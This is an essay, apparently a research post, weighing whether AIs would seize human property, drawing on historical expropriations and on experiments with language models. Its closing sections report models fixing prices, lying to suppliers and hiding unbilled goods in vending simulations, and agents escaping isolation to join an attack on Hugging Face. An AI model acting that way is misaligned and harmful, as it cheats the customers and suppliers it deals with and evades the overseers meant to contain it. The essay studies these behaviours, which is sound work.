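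Grace acknowledges another difference, which favours the ants. Ants can do many things that we can't, while AIs may one day do everything better than humans can. She thinks this might happen long after AIs become very powerful. Until then, her argument gives AIs a reason to hire people, but it does little to show whether AIs would let people keep their savings afterwards.

### What people owe pigs

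Ants don't understand what a trade is, but Filan thought most animals understand not wanting to die. People kill pigs anyway, so he doubted that a failure to communicate was the whole problem.

Assadi again answered that animals are violent too. Wild hogs, cattle and horses kill people. Chickens don't, but he was sure they would if they were as big as dinosaurs. He thought many more people might be vegetarian if animals had always refrained from violence. As evidence, he could offer only a religious tradition in which animals stop eating meat when the Messiah comes, and he admitted that this might not be evidence at all.

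Filan objected that Assadi's argument had never relied on reciprocity. If people should spare pigs to set AIs a good example, it shouldn't matter whether the pigs are peaceful.

He was right about the original argument, but Assadi could add reciprocity to it. AIs might adopt the rule "respect the property of anyone who respects yours". Humans, unlike pigs, could meet that condition by honouring AIs' titles and contracts. The rule would also suit an AI that expected to become obsolete, because an obsolete AI can keep its promises as well as any other.

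Assadi's remark about chickens also applies to people. He gives chickens no credit for sparing us because they are too weak to do otherwise, and an AI might give humans no credit for leaving its data centres alone for the same reason. People could earn some credit by leaving AIs' property alone while they are still strong enough to take it. But AIs own almost nothing at present, and the law allows their makers to take whatever the AIs produce.

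Filan and Assadi also disagreed about what AIs would want from us. People kill pigs because pigs taste good, but Assadi thought it silly to worry that AIs would want our bodies for their atoms, since nearly all the matter humans control is outside our bodies. Filan accepted this but added that people need some of that matter to live. If Assadi is right, AIs have less reason to kill us than we have to kill pigs. But they would instead want our farms, mines and power stations, which are the property his argument is supposed to protect.

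### Taxes that mostly fall on humans

AIs might take much less than everything humans own. Filan asked whether Assadi expected a war in which humans lost, say, 10 per cent of their property. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no property rights. Even if AIs had such rights, he expects a future of states with different mixes of humans and AIs, in which wars and revolutions continue and some people lose what they own. He also accepts that seizing part of a group's property can be profitable. He considers Thomas Jefferson's plan to press American Indians into selling most of their land economically rational, though he did not call it just.

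So his argument is mainly a reason to think AIs wouldn't take everything humans own, and they could take a lot without going that far. The simplest way might be a heavy tax on land. The law wouldn't have to mention humans if they owned land and most AIs didn't.

Suppose a field earns 5 a year in rent and the interest rate is 5 per cent, so the field is worth 100. The legislature imposes a yearly tax of 5 per cent of the land's value. The price falls to 50, because the buyer collects 5 in rent, pays 2.5 in tax and keeps 2.5, which is 5 per cent of 50. The person who owns the field when the legislature announces the tax loses half its value, even if she sells the next day. An AI that buys it from her loses nothing, because the lower price makes up for the tax. A tax of 45 per cent would push the price down to 10.

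A land tax can take as much from the owner as seizing half of her field, or nine tenths of it, but it gives other AIs less reason to be alarmed. Governments already tax land, and a formula lets each AI work out exactly what it would owe, which is nothing if it owns no land. After an open seizure, each AI would have to guess whether its own property was next.

AIs might still worry that others would later tax them in the same way, and they would have good reason to if the tax fell on everyone who lives on savings. Suppose humans own 10 per cent of all wealth, retired AIs own another 10 and working AIs own 80. People and AIs that don't work have to pay 5 per cent of their wealth each year, and working AIs share the proceeds. The tax raises 1 per cent of all wealth a year, so each working AI receives 1.25 per cent of its own wealth. But once it retires, it has to pay 5 per cent a year itself.

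If the AI values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, and expects to live on its savings indefinitely after losing its job, the tax benefits it only if it expects to keep working for more than about 31 years. Better models arrive so often that few AIs could be confident of working that long, so most would vote against the tax for fear of becoming obsolete.

The AIs could avoid this problem by drafting the law more carefully. They might exempt savings from wages earned after 2060. Humans who had stopped earning by then would pay on everything, while AIs that started work later would pay nothing, even after they became obsolete. An AI would still have to worry that its successors would change the date to 2070. But that might frighten it less than the abolition of property, particularly if it had time to spend its savings or move them abroad.

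AIs could take a great deal slowly without a new law. If humans came to rely on AIs to manage their investments, a fee of 2 per cent a year would leave an owner after fifty years with 36 per cent of what she would otherwise have had. Because she agreed to the fee, this might not count as expropriation, and other AIs would see it as ordinary business and have no reason to strike or boycott anyone over it.

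The slow methods leave humans with something, which could be enough for a long time. If the economy grew quickly, people might pay heavy taxes and fees and still get richer every year. They would be in danger if the prices of food, land or energy rose faster than their remaining income.

### What keeps a line in place

A rule that protects some owners and not others lasts longest if everyone can tell which owners it protects. Otherwise owners have to keep arguing about borderline cases, and the strong can gradually reclassify owners whose property they want. It also helps if nobody is close to the line between protected and unprotected, since owners who barely qualify for protection have the most reason to resist the rule. Finally, the protected owners must not expect to lose protection later. The table applies these tests to four rules that AIs might adopt.

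| Who keeps their property | Is the marker clear? | Who is just inside the line? | Could an AI end up outside it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who does useful work | No, because it depends on demand | The oldest AIs still working | Yes, when better models arrive |
| Superb coordinators | Only if there is a sharp leap in ability | AIs that barely made the leap | Yes, if there are more leaps |
| Anyone whose wages came after a set date | Yes | AIs that began work just after it | Yes, if successors move the date |
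| AIs | Yes, at first | Perhaps nobody | Not unless the rule itself changes |

The AI-only rule protects AIs best because an AI can lose its job or its lead, but it can't become human. If AIs could be sure that their successors would keep to this rule, they could rob people without endangering themselves, and the precedent argument would fail.

AIs that robbed humans probably couldn't be quite sure of keeping their own property, because the humans they robbed would be obsolete as well as human. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its successors will conclude that the obsolete can't own things, and rob it as a result. By the earlier calculation, this risk would easily deter a risk-neutral AI from robbing humans if humans own 2 per cent of all wealth, but not if they own half.

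AIs could try to prevent that conclusion by guaranteeing obsolete AIs' property in the same law that takes humans' property. That would help, but AIs could later repeal this guarantee, as they had repealed the legal guarantees that protected humans.

The marker may also become less clear. Assadi expects AIs to join mixed organisations with humans over many years. Both might then own shares in the same company and lend each other money. This would complicate a seizure but not prevent it. If an AI had lent a woman money to buy a house, for instance, the new owner could take over the debt along with the house, and the AI would still get paid.

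Digital copies of people might do more to blur the line between humans and AIs. Filan said he would consider an emulated human to be human, but it would share many of an AI's advantages. Somebody might also train an AI to resemble a particular person. If a court had trouble telling whether a shareholder was an emulated woman or an AI trained on her letters, a law that took the woman's shares would also worry the AI.

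## What happened when strong human groups took from weak ones?

Nobody can yet observe whether AIs would be alarmed to see humans lose their property. But people have often robbed one group while respecting the property of another, and other owners have often watched. Those owners sometimes thought they would be next, and the harm to the takers ranged from almost none to severe.

### Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenians wanted Melos to submit and pay tribute. Thucydides, an exiled Athenian general, presents the negotiations as a dialogue in the fifth book of his history of the war. He wasn't there and probably composed much of the dialogue himself, so it is better evidence of how Greeks thought about such a seizure than of what anyone said.

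The Athenians refused to discuss justice, so the Melians appealed to their self-interest. They said Athens should preserve the rule that people in danger are treated fairly, because Athens would need that rule if it ever fell. They also warned that other neutral cities would see what happened to Melos, expect the same treatment and become enemies of Athens.

The Athenians answered that Sparta would not treat them too harshly if it won. They were more afraid of their own subjects, who would think Athens weak if it left a small island alone. They agreed that others were watching, but they expected fear to make them obey. The Melians asked whether the subjects put a neutral island in the same class as Athenian colonies and defeated rebels. The Athenians replied that the subjects saw no difference and assumed that any city still free was too strong to attack.

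Melos resisted Athens and lost. The Athenians killed the men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled 500 of their own people on the island.

For some time Athens seems to have suffered very little for its treatment of Melos. Then in 413 BC it lost a fleet and an army in Sicily, and Thucydides writes that neutral cities became eager to join the war against it, because they thought Athens would have attacked them next if it had won. They were reacting to the invasion of Sicily at least as much as to Melos, and they acted only when Athens looked weak.

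In 405 BC the Spartans captured almost all of Athens's remaining ships. The historian Xenophon says that nobody in Athens slept the night the news arrived, because people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos and several other cities. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in earlier wars. Instead, Sparta made Athens tear down its long walls, give up nearly all its ships and obey Sparta. The Spartan commander also returned Melos to the surviving Melians.

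The Melians correctly predicted that Athens would one day need mercy, but Sparta granted it, as the Athenians had expected. Fear of setting a precedent could have restrained Athens in 416 only if the Athenians had expected both to lose the war and to be treated as they had treated others.

### Lenders whom a king could replace

English kings protected Jewish moneylenders for more than a century and then ruined them. In *Confiscation by the Ruler* (1992), the economist Yoram Barzel attributes both policies to the kings' financial interests. The Church forbade Christians to charge one another interest. Jews could lend to Christians but do almost no other business with them. They usually charged about 43 per cent a year, and the king taxed them heavily. Barzel cites one historian's estimate that the Crown collected about £3,000 a year from Jews in the later twelfth century, roughly a seventh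 of its revenue, but another historian told him that the share was lower.

Suppose Jewish lenders have £1,000 out on loan at 43 per cent and will continue lending as long as they can keep 15 per cent. The king can then tax them up to £280 a year, so he gains from seizing the £1,000 instead only if he can earn more than 28 per cent on it. Then Italian lenders arrive and charge 25 per cent. The Jewish lenders have to match them, so the king can collect only £100 a year in tax, and he gains from seizing the money if he can earn more than 10 per cent on it.

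Italians began lending in England in 1223 and were prominent by mid-century. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable goods, and more such taxes followed. Edward I expelled the Jews in 1290. *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (Veitch, 1986) cites a rough estimate that Jewish wealth in England was no more than £6,000 by 1274, or about two years of what the Crown had once collected from them. Italian merchants were then spending more than £23,000 on English wool in a typical year, so the king had much more reason to keep the Italians happy.

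Like the Jews, the Italians were foreigners who lent money and depended on the king's protection, so they had reason to fear the same treatment. Yet Barzel finds that they did not consider themselves vulnerable, and says the reason "eludes" him. They may have thought that being Christian protected them. They also profited from the Jews' ruin. Canterbury priory, for example, borrowed from Jews before 1244 and from Italians for the next fifty years.

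The Riccardi of Lucca were wrong to feel safe. They had been bankers to Edward I of England for 22 years, but he seized their assets in 1294, when he needed money for a war with France. He soon found other Italians to lend to him. In France, the king expelled the Jews in 1306 and a year later arrested the Templars, a crusading order that had also become a major lender. Barzel notes that the French king, like the English one, acted after Italian lenders had acquired a large role.

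In Veitch's model, an agreement between a king and his lenders lasts only while each side gains more by continuing it than by ending it, and an injured party's only remedy is to stop dealing. That remedy is weak if the king has another group of lenders waiting. Taking from one group at a time also left the others free to carry on lending. The merchant guilds of the period existed to prevent this, but the Jews, the Templars and the Italians had no guild in common.

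The Italians didn't oppose the first seizure and later lost their own property, but this may not support the precedent argument, because Edward would have needed money in 1294 whether or not he had robbed the Jews. If the first seizure didn't make the second more likely, the Italians would have gained nothing by opposing the first.

### Slavery and secure property

For two centuries American slaveholders took the work of enslaved people, who had no legal right to anything they earned. Meanwhile, white people's property was secure enough to support banks, mortgages and an enormous trade in cotton. Nearly all white southerners saw slavery up close, but very few concluded that they might be enslaved too.

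The law gave white families good reason to feel safe from slavery. Under a 1662 Virginia statute, children inherited their mother's status, and other colonies adopted similar rules, so a white family could lose its money or land without coming any closer to slavery.

Abraham Lincoln challenged this confidence in a private note of the 1850s. If lighter people may enslave darker ones, he wrote, then the first person you meet with fairer skin than yours may enslave you. If the more intelligent may enslave the less intelligent, then so may the first person you meet who is cleverer than you. His logic is hard to fault, and his second case resembles the one AIs would face. But slaveholders had never applied either rule to whites. Their rule was that white people could own Black people, which they could apply without comparing complexions or testing intelligence.

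Nearly half a million free Black Americans lived in the United States in 1860, and they had reason to see slavery as a threat to themselves. Kidnappers sold some of them into slavery, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered free Black residents to leave the state or face enslavement. Many fought slavery for decades, but few could vote, and they could do little to punish slaveholders on their own.

The Supreme Court's *Dred Scott* decision of 1857 is some evidence against the claim that robbing one group makes all property less secure. The court held that Black people could not be American citizens. In the same decision, it strengthened slaveholders' property rights by holding that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories, because a ban would deprive slaveholders of their property without due process of law.

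Slavery eventually led to a war that the slaveholders lost, and the government freed about four million people without compensating most of their owners. Some white northerners had opposed slavery out of self-interest, because they feared that slave labour would undercut their wages in the west or that slaveholders would control the federal government. But hardly any of them feared being enslaved themselves, and by then the line between white and Black had protected white people's property for two hundred years.

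### The Cherokees

Assadi uses the removal of the Cherokees to argue that robbing the weak can be a mistake even for a much stronger party. Thomas Jefferson wanted American Indians to replace hunting with more intensive farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, as Assadi put it to Filan, and the United States could have the rest. The Cherokees did so, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. But settlers kept invading their land, and Andrew Jackson's government decided to send them west. Assadi thinks other tribes learned from the removal that the United States did not keep its promises, so they became harder to negotiate with and later wars cost more.

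He draws too sharp a contrast between the two presidents. In 1802 Jefferson's government promised Georgia that it would end Indian ownership of land within the state. In 1803 Jefferson wrote to William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay them. He added that if a tribe went to war, seizing all its land and driving it across the Mississippi would be an example to others. Like the Athenians at Melos, he expected the others to learn that they should submit.

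Jackson's government used a treaty to take the Cherokees' land. It signed the treaty in 1835 with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority from their own government, and promised $5 million for everything the nation owned in the east. The Senate approved it by one vote more than required. Soldiers forced the Cherokees out in 1838, after Jackson had left office, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

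Assadi gives no evidence that other tribes changed their conduct because of this. The Second Seminole War, which began in 1835, cost the United States more than $30 million, several times what it had promised the Cherokees. But the Seminoles were resisting their own removal and had started fighting before the army moved the Cherokees. The later wars in the west had more immediate causes. In 1868, for example, the government guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota, and in 1877 it took the hills. Tribes kept signing treaties until Congress stopped making them in 1871. They may well have distrusted the United States, but they had nobody else to sign with. Assadi's claim is plausible, but establishing it would take a close study of what western tribes knew and said about the Cherokees.

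White landowners were in a better position to punish the government, but there is no sign that removal made them fear for their own property. Federal land sales reached about $25 million in 1836, then a record, and some of that land had belonged to Indians a few years earlier. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens in a lottery, while the federal government paid for the soldiers who carried out the removal. Even if removal made later wars more expensive, most of the people who gained from it never bore that cost.

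The case also weakens Assadi's hope that a shared legal system would protect humans. The Cherokees had made treaties with the United States for decades, and they used its courts. In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear their suit against Georgia because it considered them a dependent nation, not a foreign state. A year later, in a case brought by a missionary, it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and the president did not enforce it. The Cherokees were only partly inside the American legal system, and humans may be in the same position in a legal system that AIs run.

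### Tasmania

Assadi considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that was clearly rational for those who carried it out. The sea cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost technologies that people elsewhere kept. When the British arrived, Assadi writes, the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The colonists killed many of them in a short war and removed the rest to a penal colony, where they slowly died out.

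Several parts of this account need correcting. The place of exile was Flinders Island, in the strait between Tasmania and the mainland, not Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, as Assadi told Filan he thought. It was not formally a penal colony, although the people there were not free to go home. Most of them died of diseases such as influenza and pneumonia. Assadi says the Tasmanians may have been unable to light new fires, but acknowledges that this is disputed. Some researchers think European visitors never saw them do it. He also calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, though he mentions descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters. There are other lines of descent too, and thousands of Tasmanians today are Aboriginal.

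His most important mistake is claiming that negotiation was impossible. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, who worked for the colonial government, travelled around the island with Aboriginal companions and persuaded most of the surviving groups to stop fighting. In 1846 Aboriginal Tasmanians on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, complaining of a broken promise. They said that Robinson had made an agreement with them on the governor's behalf, and that they had kept their side of it.

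The fighting over Tasmania killed more than 200 colonists, and in 1830 the governor spent about £30,000 on a line of some 2,200 men who swept across the settled districts and captured two Aboriginal people. But the colonists gained an island almost as large as Ireland.

Hardly anyone who saw the colonists take Tasmania from its Aboriginal people could punish them for it. Aboriginal people on the mainland had been out of contact with Tasmania for thousands of years, and the colonists' own land titles were never in danger. In London, the minister responsible for the colonies warned in 1830 that the extinction of the Aboriginal Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on the British government's character. He was worried about the government's reputation, but no trading partner was threatening to stop trading with Britain.

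Assadi concludes that AIs are most likely to rob humans if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs meets humanity suddenly, and the Tasmanian case supports this. He finds it reassuring that AIs will probably develop gradually and within the same property system as humans. But the Cherokees had dealt with the United States for decades before their removal, which is a reason to doubt that reassurance.

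### Conquered people who kept their property

Total expropriation is unusual even after a conquest, as Assadi points out. Some Indian royal families kept their lands throughout British rule. The rulers of Hyderabad lost their state only in 1948, to independent India. In Mexico, members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. Assadi also told Filan how the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser called Yelü Chucai pointed out that they could tax them instead. (Assadi calls him a Mongol nobleman, but he was a Khitan, from a people who had once ruled part of northern China.)

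All these people were useful to their conquerors. Chinese farmers paid taxes. Aztec nobles made Mexico easier to govern, Assadi says, because people were used to obeying them. Tlaxcala had supplied thousands of soldiers for the war against the Aztecs, and Indian princes governed large territories that the British would otherwise have had to run themselves. None of these groups owned a great deal while being unable to do anything for those in power.

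British India supplies better evidence for Assadi's argument, though he doesn't mention it. In the decade before 1857, the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, took over one princely state after another, often because a ruler had died without a son of his own. In 1856 it annexed Awadh, the home of many of its Indian soldiers. A large part of its army rebelled the next year, joined by some of the rulers and landholders it had dispossessed. The soldiers also had grievances over pay and religion, so historians still argue about how much the annexations mattered. But in 1858, after Britain had suffered heavy losses putting down the rebellion, Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and to seek no more territory. In this case, people saw the seizures as a threat to themselves. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had weapons, and the British needed their cooperation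 to govern India.

### Investors who watch their own country

The few cases so far are well known because they were dramatic, but modern foreign investment offers a larger sample. Between 1990 and 2013, governments in some 110 countries nationalised at least 150 foreign investments, and foreign investors publicly sued governments more than 550 times. In *The Shield of Nationality* (2015), the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen asked which other investors react when a government breaks its contract with a foreign firm.

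She compared annual investment from one country into another. This investment fell significantly for several years after firms from the investing country sued the host government, but did not change significantly after firms of other nationalities sued. She also did 161 interviews, mostly about Ukraine, Moldova and Romania, with company heads, officials, lawyers and others.

Argentina is one of her examples. By 2012 it was years late in paying $300 million that tribunals had awarded to two American firms, and the United States suspended some of Argentina's trade benefits. That same year Argentina nationalised a Spanish-owned energy company, and Spain stopped importing Argentine biodiesel. Neither the United States nor Spain publicly raised the other's complaint. The European Union passed a non-binding resolution, and within months Argentina was seeking new investors in London.

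Wellhausen thinks the investors acted sensibly. Firms from one country rely on the same investment treaties and diplomats, and on their government's relations with the host government. If these fail to protect a Spanish firm, other Spanish firms learn something about their own safety, while a Korean firm with a different treaty and embassy learns much less. Sharing an industry doesn't have this effect, because one firm's loss may be its competitor's gain, as the Jewish lenders' ruin was for the Italians.

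Firms of other nationalities may still react, but too weakly or too slowly for her data to detect. Firms also sue only as a last resort, so disputes that don't lead to a lawsuit may work differently. But when the investors she studied saw a government break its promises to somebody else, they judged that their own position was different and stayed, which is roughly what critics of the precedent argument expect AIs to do.

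Her explanation also suggests that AIs would learn most from a seizure of human property, and so might be alarmed by it, if the same courts, registries and laws protected their own property. This gives some support to Hanson's hope for a single law and to Assadi's plan to bring AIs into the existing one. If AIs had their own courts, seizures of human property could worry them as little as a Spanish firm's loss of its refinery worries a Korean firm.

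Wellhausen also found that governments broke more contracts when their foreign investors came from many different countries, because they could then lose the investors from one country without losing much foreign capital. Something similar could happen with AIs, though Assadi expects a variety of them to make humans safer. If AIs fell into a dozen groups, each with its own protections, a strong AI could rob the owners in one group and keep trading with the other eleven.

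### The pattern, and how far it applies to AIs

| Seizure | Who watched | Did they fear being next? | What it cost the taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melos | Neutral and subject cities | Some neutrals, once Athens was weak | Little at first, then some new enemies |
| Jewish lenders in England | Italian lenders | Apparently not | Tax revenue, by then much reduced |
| American slavery | Free white people | Hardly any | Little for two centuries, then war and abolition |
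| Cherokee removal | White landowners and other tribes | Landowners did not; tribes perhaps did | The removal itself, and possibly costlier wars |
| Tasmania | Colonists and officials in London | No | A local war |
| Annexations in India | Indian soldiers, princes and landholders | Many did | The rebellion of 1857 |
| Broken investment contracts | Other foreign investors | Mainly those from the same country | Investment from that country |

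A seizure hurt the taker most when the taker relied on the people watching and those people thought the same could happen to them. In Assadi's scenario, strong AIs do rely on weaker ones, so the outcome depends on whether the weaker AIs think they are in the same danger as humans. The human record suggests that they might not, even when an outsider would say they should. The Italian bankers had more in common with the Jewish lenders than most AIs would have with people.

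The cases can't settle this, however, because almost nobody in them expected to join the victims' group. A white planter knew he would never be Black, and a colonist knew he would never be an Aboriginal Tasmanian. Assadi's AIs would expect to become obsolete, as humans had, so they might be more likely to see the loss of an obsolete owner's property as a threat to their own. They might also live long enough to suffer the consequences of taking it, whereas Jackson died in 1845, well before most of the western wars that Assadi thinks he made worse.

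However, nearly all the victims could work or fight, while obsolete humans could do neither. Enslaved people were valuable to their owners, who therefore had a reason to keep them alive.

People who took from weaker groups often acted out of hatred or bad judgement as well as greed. Assadi uses this to discount some of the worst cases. He says Jackson was a racist who acted against his country's interests, and he told Filan that if Hitler had just borrowed money to buy land in eastern Europe, it would have been wasteful but otherwise fine. It is fair to say that these men don't show what a calculating AI would do, but setting aside every seizure that looks foolish in hindsight leaves a history in which rational people rarely steal. AIs may not always be rational either, and Assadi accepts that some could develop nationalist ideologies.

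Famous cases are also a poor sample. Five years before Melos, Athens killed the men of Scione, a city that had revolted, and enslaved the women and children. Thucydides reports this in a single sentence, and few people now remember it. Many other successful seizures must have left even less trace, which would make robbery look more dangerous for the robber than it was. But restraint leaves little trace either. A king who considered robbing his bankers, but decided against it because of how his other lenders would react, would probably have left no record of it.

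## Do today's AI models protect their reputations, or treat humans and AIs differently?

Experiments can test AIs directly, while the history of human conquest and confiscation is only indirect evidence about them. Researchers can give current models play money and partners, and see whether the models behave better when bad behaviour is likely to hurt them later. Most of these experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

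### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play simple repeated games against one another and against strategies meant to resemble human play. The models did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games that reward self-interest, but worse in games that required coordination. GPT-4 was especially unforgiving. If its partner failed to cooperate once, it refused to cooperate in every later round.

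Anyone who cheated GPT-4 early on would therefore end up worse off. Suppose the payoffs are those in Salib and Goldstein's contract example: 3 each for honest trade, 1 each if both cheat, and 5 for cheating an honest partner. Someone who cheated GPT-4 in the first of ten rounds would finish with 14, compared with 30 for honest trade. But someone who cheated only in the last round would finish with 32. An AI whose trade with humans was about to end would be in much the same position as a player in the last round.

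Models' willingness to cooperate can also depend on the language they are using. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) describes repeated prisoner's dilemmas in several languages. Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went on, as they would if they had noticed that cooperation benefited them. But some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin. The benefit of future cooperation is the same in any language, so some of this cooperation probably came from habits picked up in training.

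*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models have become more alike in how they compete, but their cooperation still varies between developers and generations. This matters for the precedent argument because an AI deciding whether to rob humans has to guess how later generations will behave.

### Do models care how others were treated?

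GPT-4 held grudges on its own behalf. Obsolete humans would need AIs to hold them on behalf of others too.

Researchers study this with the donor game. In each round, one player can give some of its resources to another, who receives more than the donor gave up. Giving improves a player's reputation, and refusing damages it. The two players may never meet again, so the donor gains only if its improved reputation makes other players more generous to it later.

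Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of models play this game over many generations. Donors could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After each generation, the most successful players stayed on, and new players could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude did even better when players could spend resources to punish one another, but the other two models did not. Results varied between runs of the same model.

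So at least one 2024 model could sustain cooperation through reputation. But the game has a well-known problem if refusing to give always damages a player's reputation, because a player that refuses to help a miser then looks like a miser too. An AI that stopped trading with a thief could have the same problem unless observers knew why it had stopped.

Every player in the donor game can be useful to the others. A closer test would add a player who never has anything to give, let some agents rob it, and see whether donors then gave those agents less.

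### Vending machines

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests models in a more realistic business. Each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints. Its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

In one series of Arena games, Claude Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottled drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. The others agreed, but Sol immediately undercut them at $2.14. Opus sold no water that night and matched the new price the next day. Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus. The management accepted complaints throughout the games but never acted on any.

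A rough calculation shows why retaliation posed little threat to Sol. Suppose each of the three machines sells 20 bottles a day at $2.15, making $13. If one undercuts the others by a cent and takes all their customers, it makes $38.40 that day, or $25.40 more than before. Once the others match its price, it makes $12.80 a day, only 20 cents less than under the original agreement, so canceling its gain would take 127 days. If the others cut their prices to $1.50 and it had to follow, they would cancel the gain in two days, but they would also make nothing.

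Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its Arena games, and broke 11 truces with its rivals. Sol broke two and Kimi one. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus recognised that fixing prices could break American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over the six games.

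Models also lied to suppliers, where the chance of getting caught was probably small. In one case from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true price was still in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

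In the same tests, two models did something close to taking property. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A human shopkeeper might well do the same, and neither model used force, but both kept what they could when the owner seemed unlikely to notice.

Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, took advantage of a competitor that badly needed stock by selling it chocolate bars at a large markup, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A competitor in that position keeps its vending machine but loses much of what the machine earns, and other businesses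 have no obvious reason to feel threatened.

These findings might suggest that AIs care little about their reputations, but Anthropic's models alone varied a great deal within about eight months of 2026:

| Claude model | Price-fixing in the Arena | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Did not start any | None found |
| Fable 5 | The only model in its games to start any | Yes |
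| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined it in all six games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | Rejected it about thirty times | Yes |

The profit from fixing prices presumably didn't change much between these tests, so differences in training are a likelier explanation than the models reassessing what a good reputation was worth. Opus 4.8 was also honest without having good business sense. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

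Honest models can still be profitable, though. GPT-6 Astra never lied in its tests and made the most money, an average of $15,515 over the year. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second with $14,428. Astra may have been honest because suppliers would deal with it again, or because OpenAI had trained it to be honest. To test which explanation is right, Andon Labs could tell half the suppliers about every lie and see whether models lied less to those suppliers.

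Each model also ran the business only a handful of times, and the models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think that knowledge makes the results irrelevant. He told reporters that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

### Telling people from AIs

The Arena gives early, rough evidence on whether models behave well only toward other AIs. The models knew their rivals were AIs, though each used a human name and nobody knew which model was behind it. Opus 5 joined those rivals in overcharging customers, as critics of the precedent argument might expect. But it also cheated the rivals repeatedly, so it wasn't applying different rules to AIs and everyone else. The comparison is loose because a competitor and a customer with a complaint want different things.

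*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave models pairs of texts describing products or scientific papers, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Asked to choose between the items, the models mostly chose the one that a model had described. The machine's descriptions might have been better, so human judges made the same choices for comparison. They generally favoured those descriptions less than the models did. *AI-AI Bias* warns that people could lose work in markets where AIs do much of the choosing.

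Such a preference could reduce what humans earn from trade with AIs, but it is very different from a rule about who may own things. The researchers did not tell the models who had written which text. A human seller could also remove the disadvantage by asking a chatbot to write her advertisement, which would not help her under a rule that only AIs may own property.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no detectable sign that models preferred their own writing to that of other models. If each model had favoured only itself, models would have been divided from one another, much as foreign investors are divided by nationality in Wellhausen's study. A preference for model-written text that all models share instead divides AIs from people, which is slightly worse for humans. However, preferring a certain style of prose may have nothing to do with how a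 model treats people who write differently.

An experimenter could test whether models treat humans and AIs differently by having them play otherwise identical bargaining games, half with a partner they believe is a human and half with one they believe is an AI. A second version could test how models respond to an AI's past cheating. The model would deal with an AI that had cheated either a human or another AI, and could ask it for a deposit before trading. If models asked for 20 credits from an AI that had cheated an AI, but only 5 from one that had cheated a human, then cheating humans would do little harm to an AI's reputation.

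### Agents that joined an attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another made contact. About 700 of them joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group.

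The incident shows that many AIs can work together against an outsider, and that AIs who see such an attack may join in rather than become alarmed. But it hardly tests the arguments from precedent and reputation. The agents owned nothing that anyone could later take. Each existed only for its task, so it could not expect to live on savings after becoming obsolete, and it had no future trade with Hugging Face or anyone else to lose.

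### How to test the fear of precedent

The vending machine models had money, but only until the simulated year ended, and no stronger model was due to arrive and take it. A direct test would have to give models lasting wealth and stronger successors that could take it.

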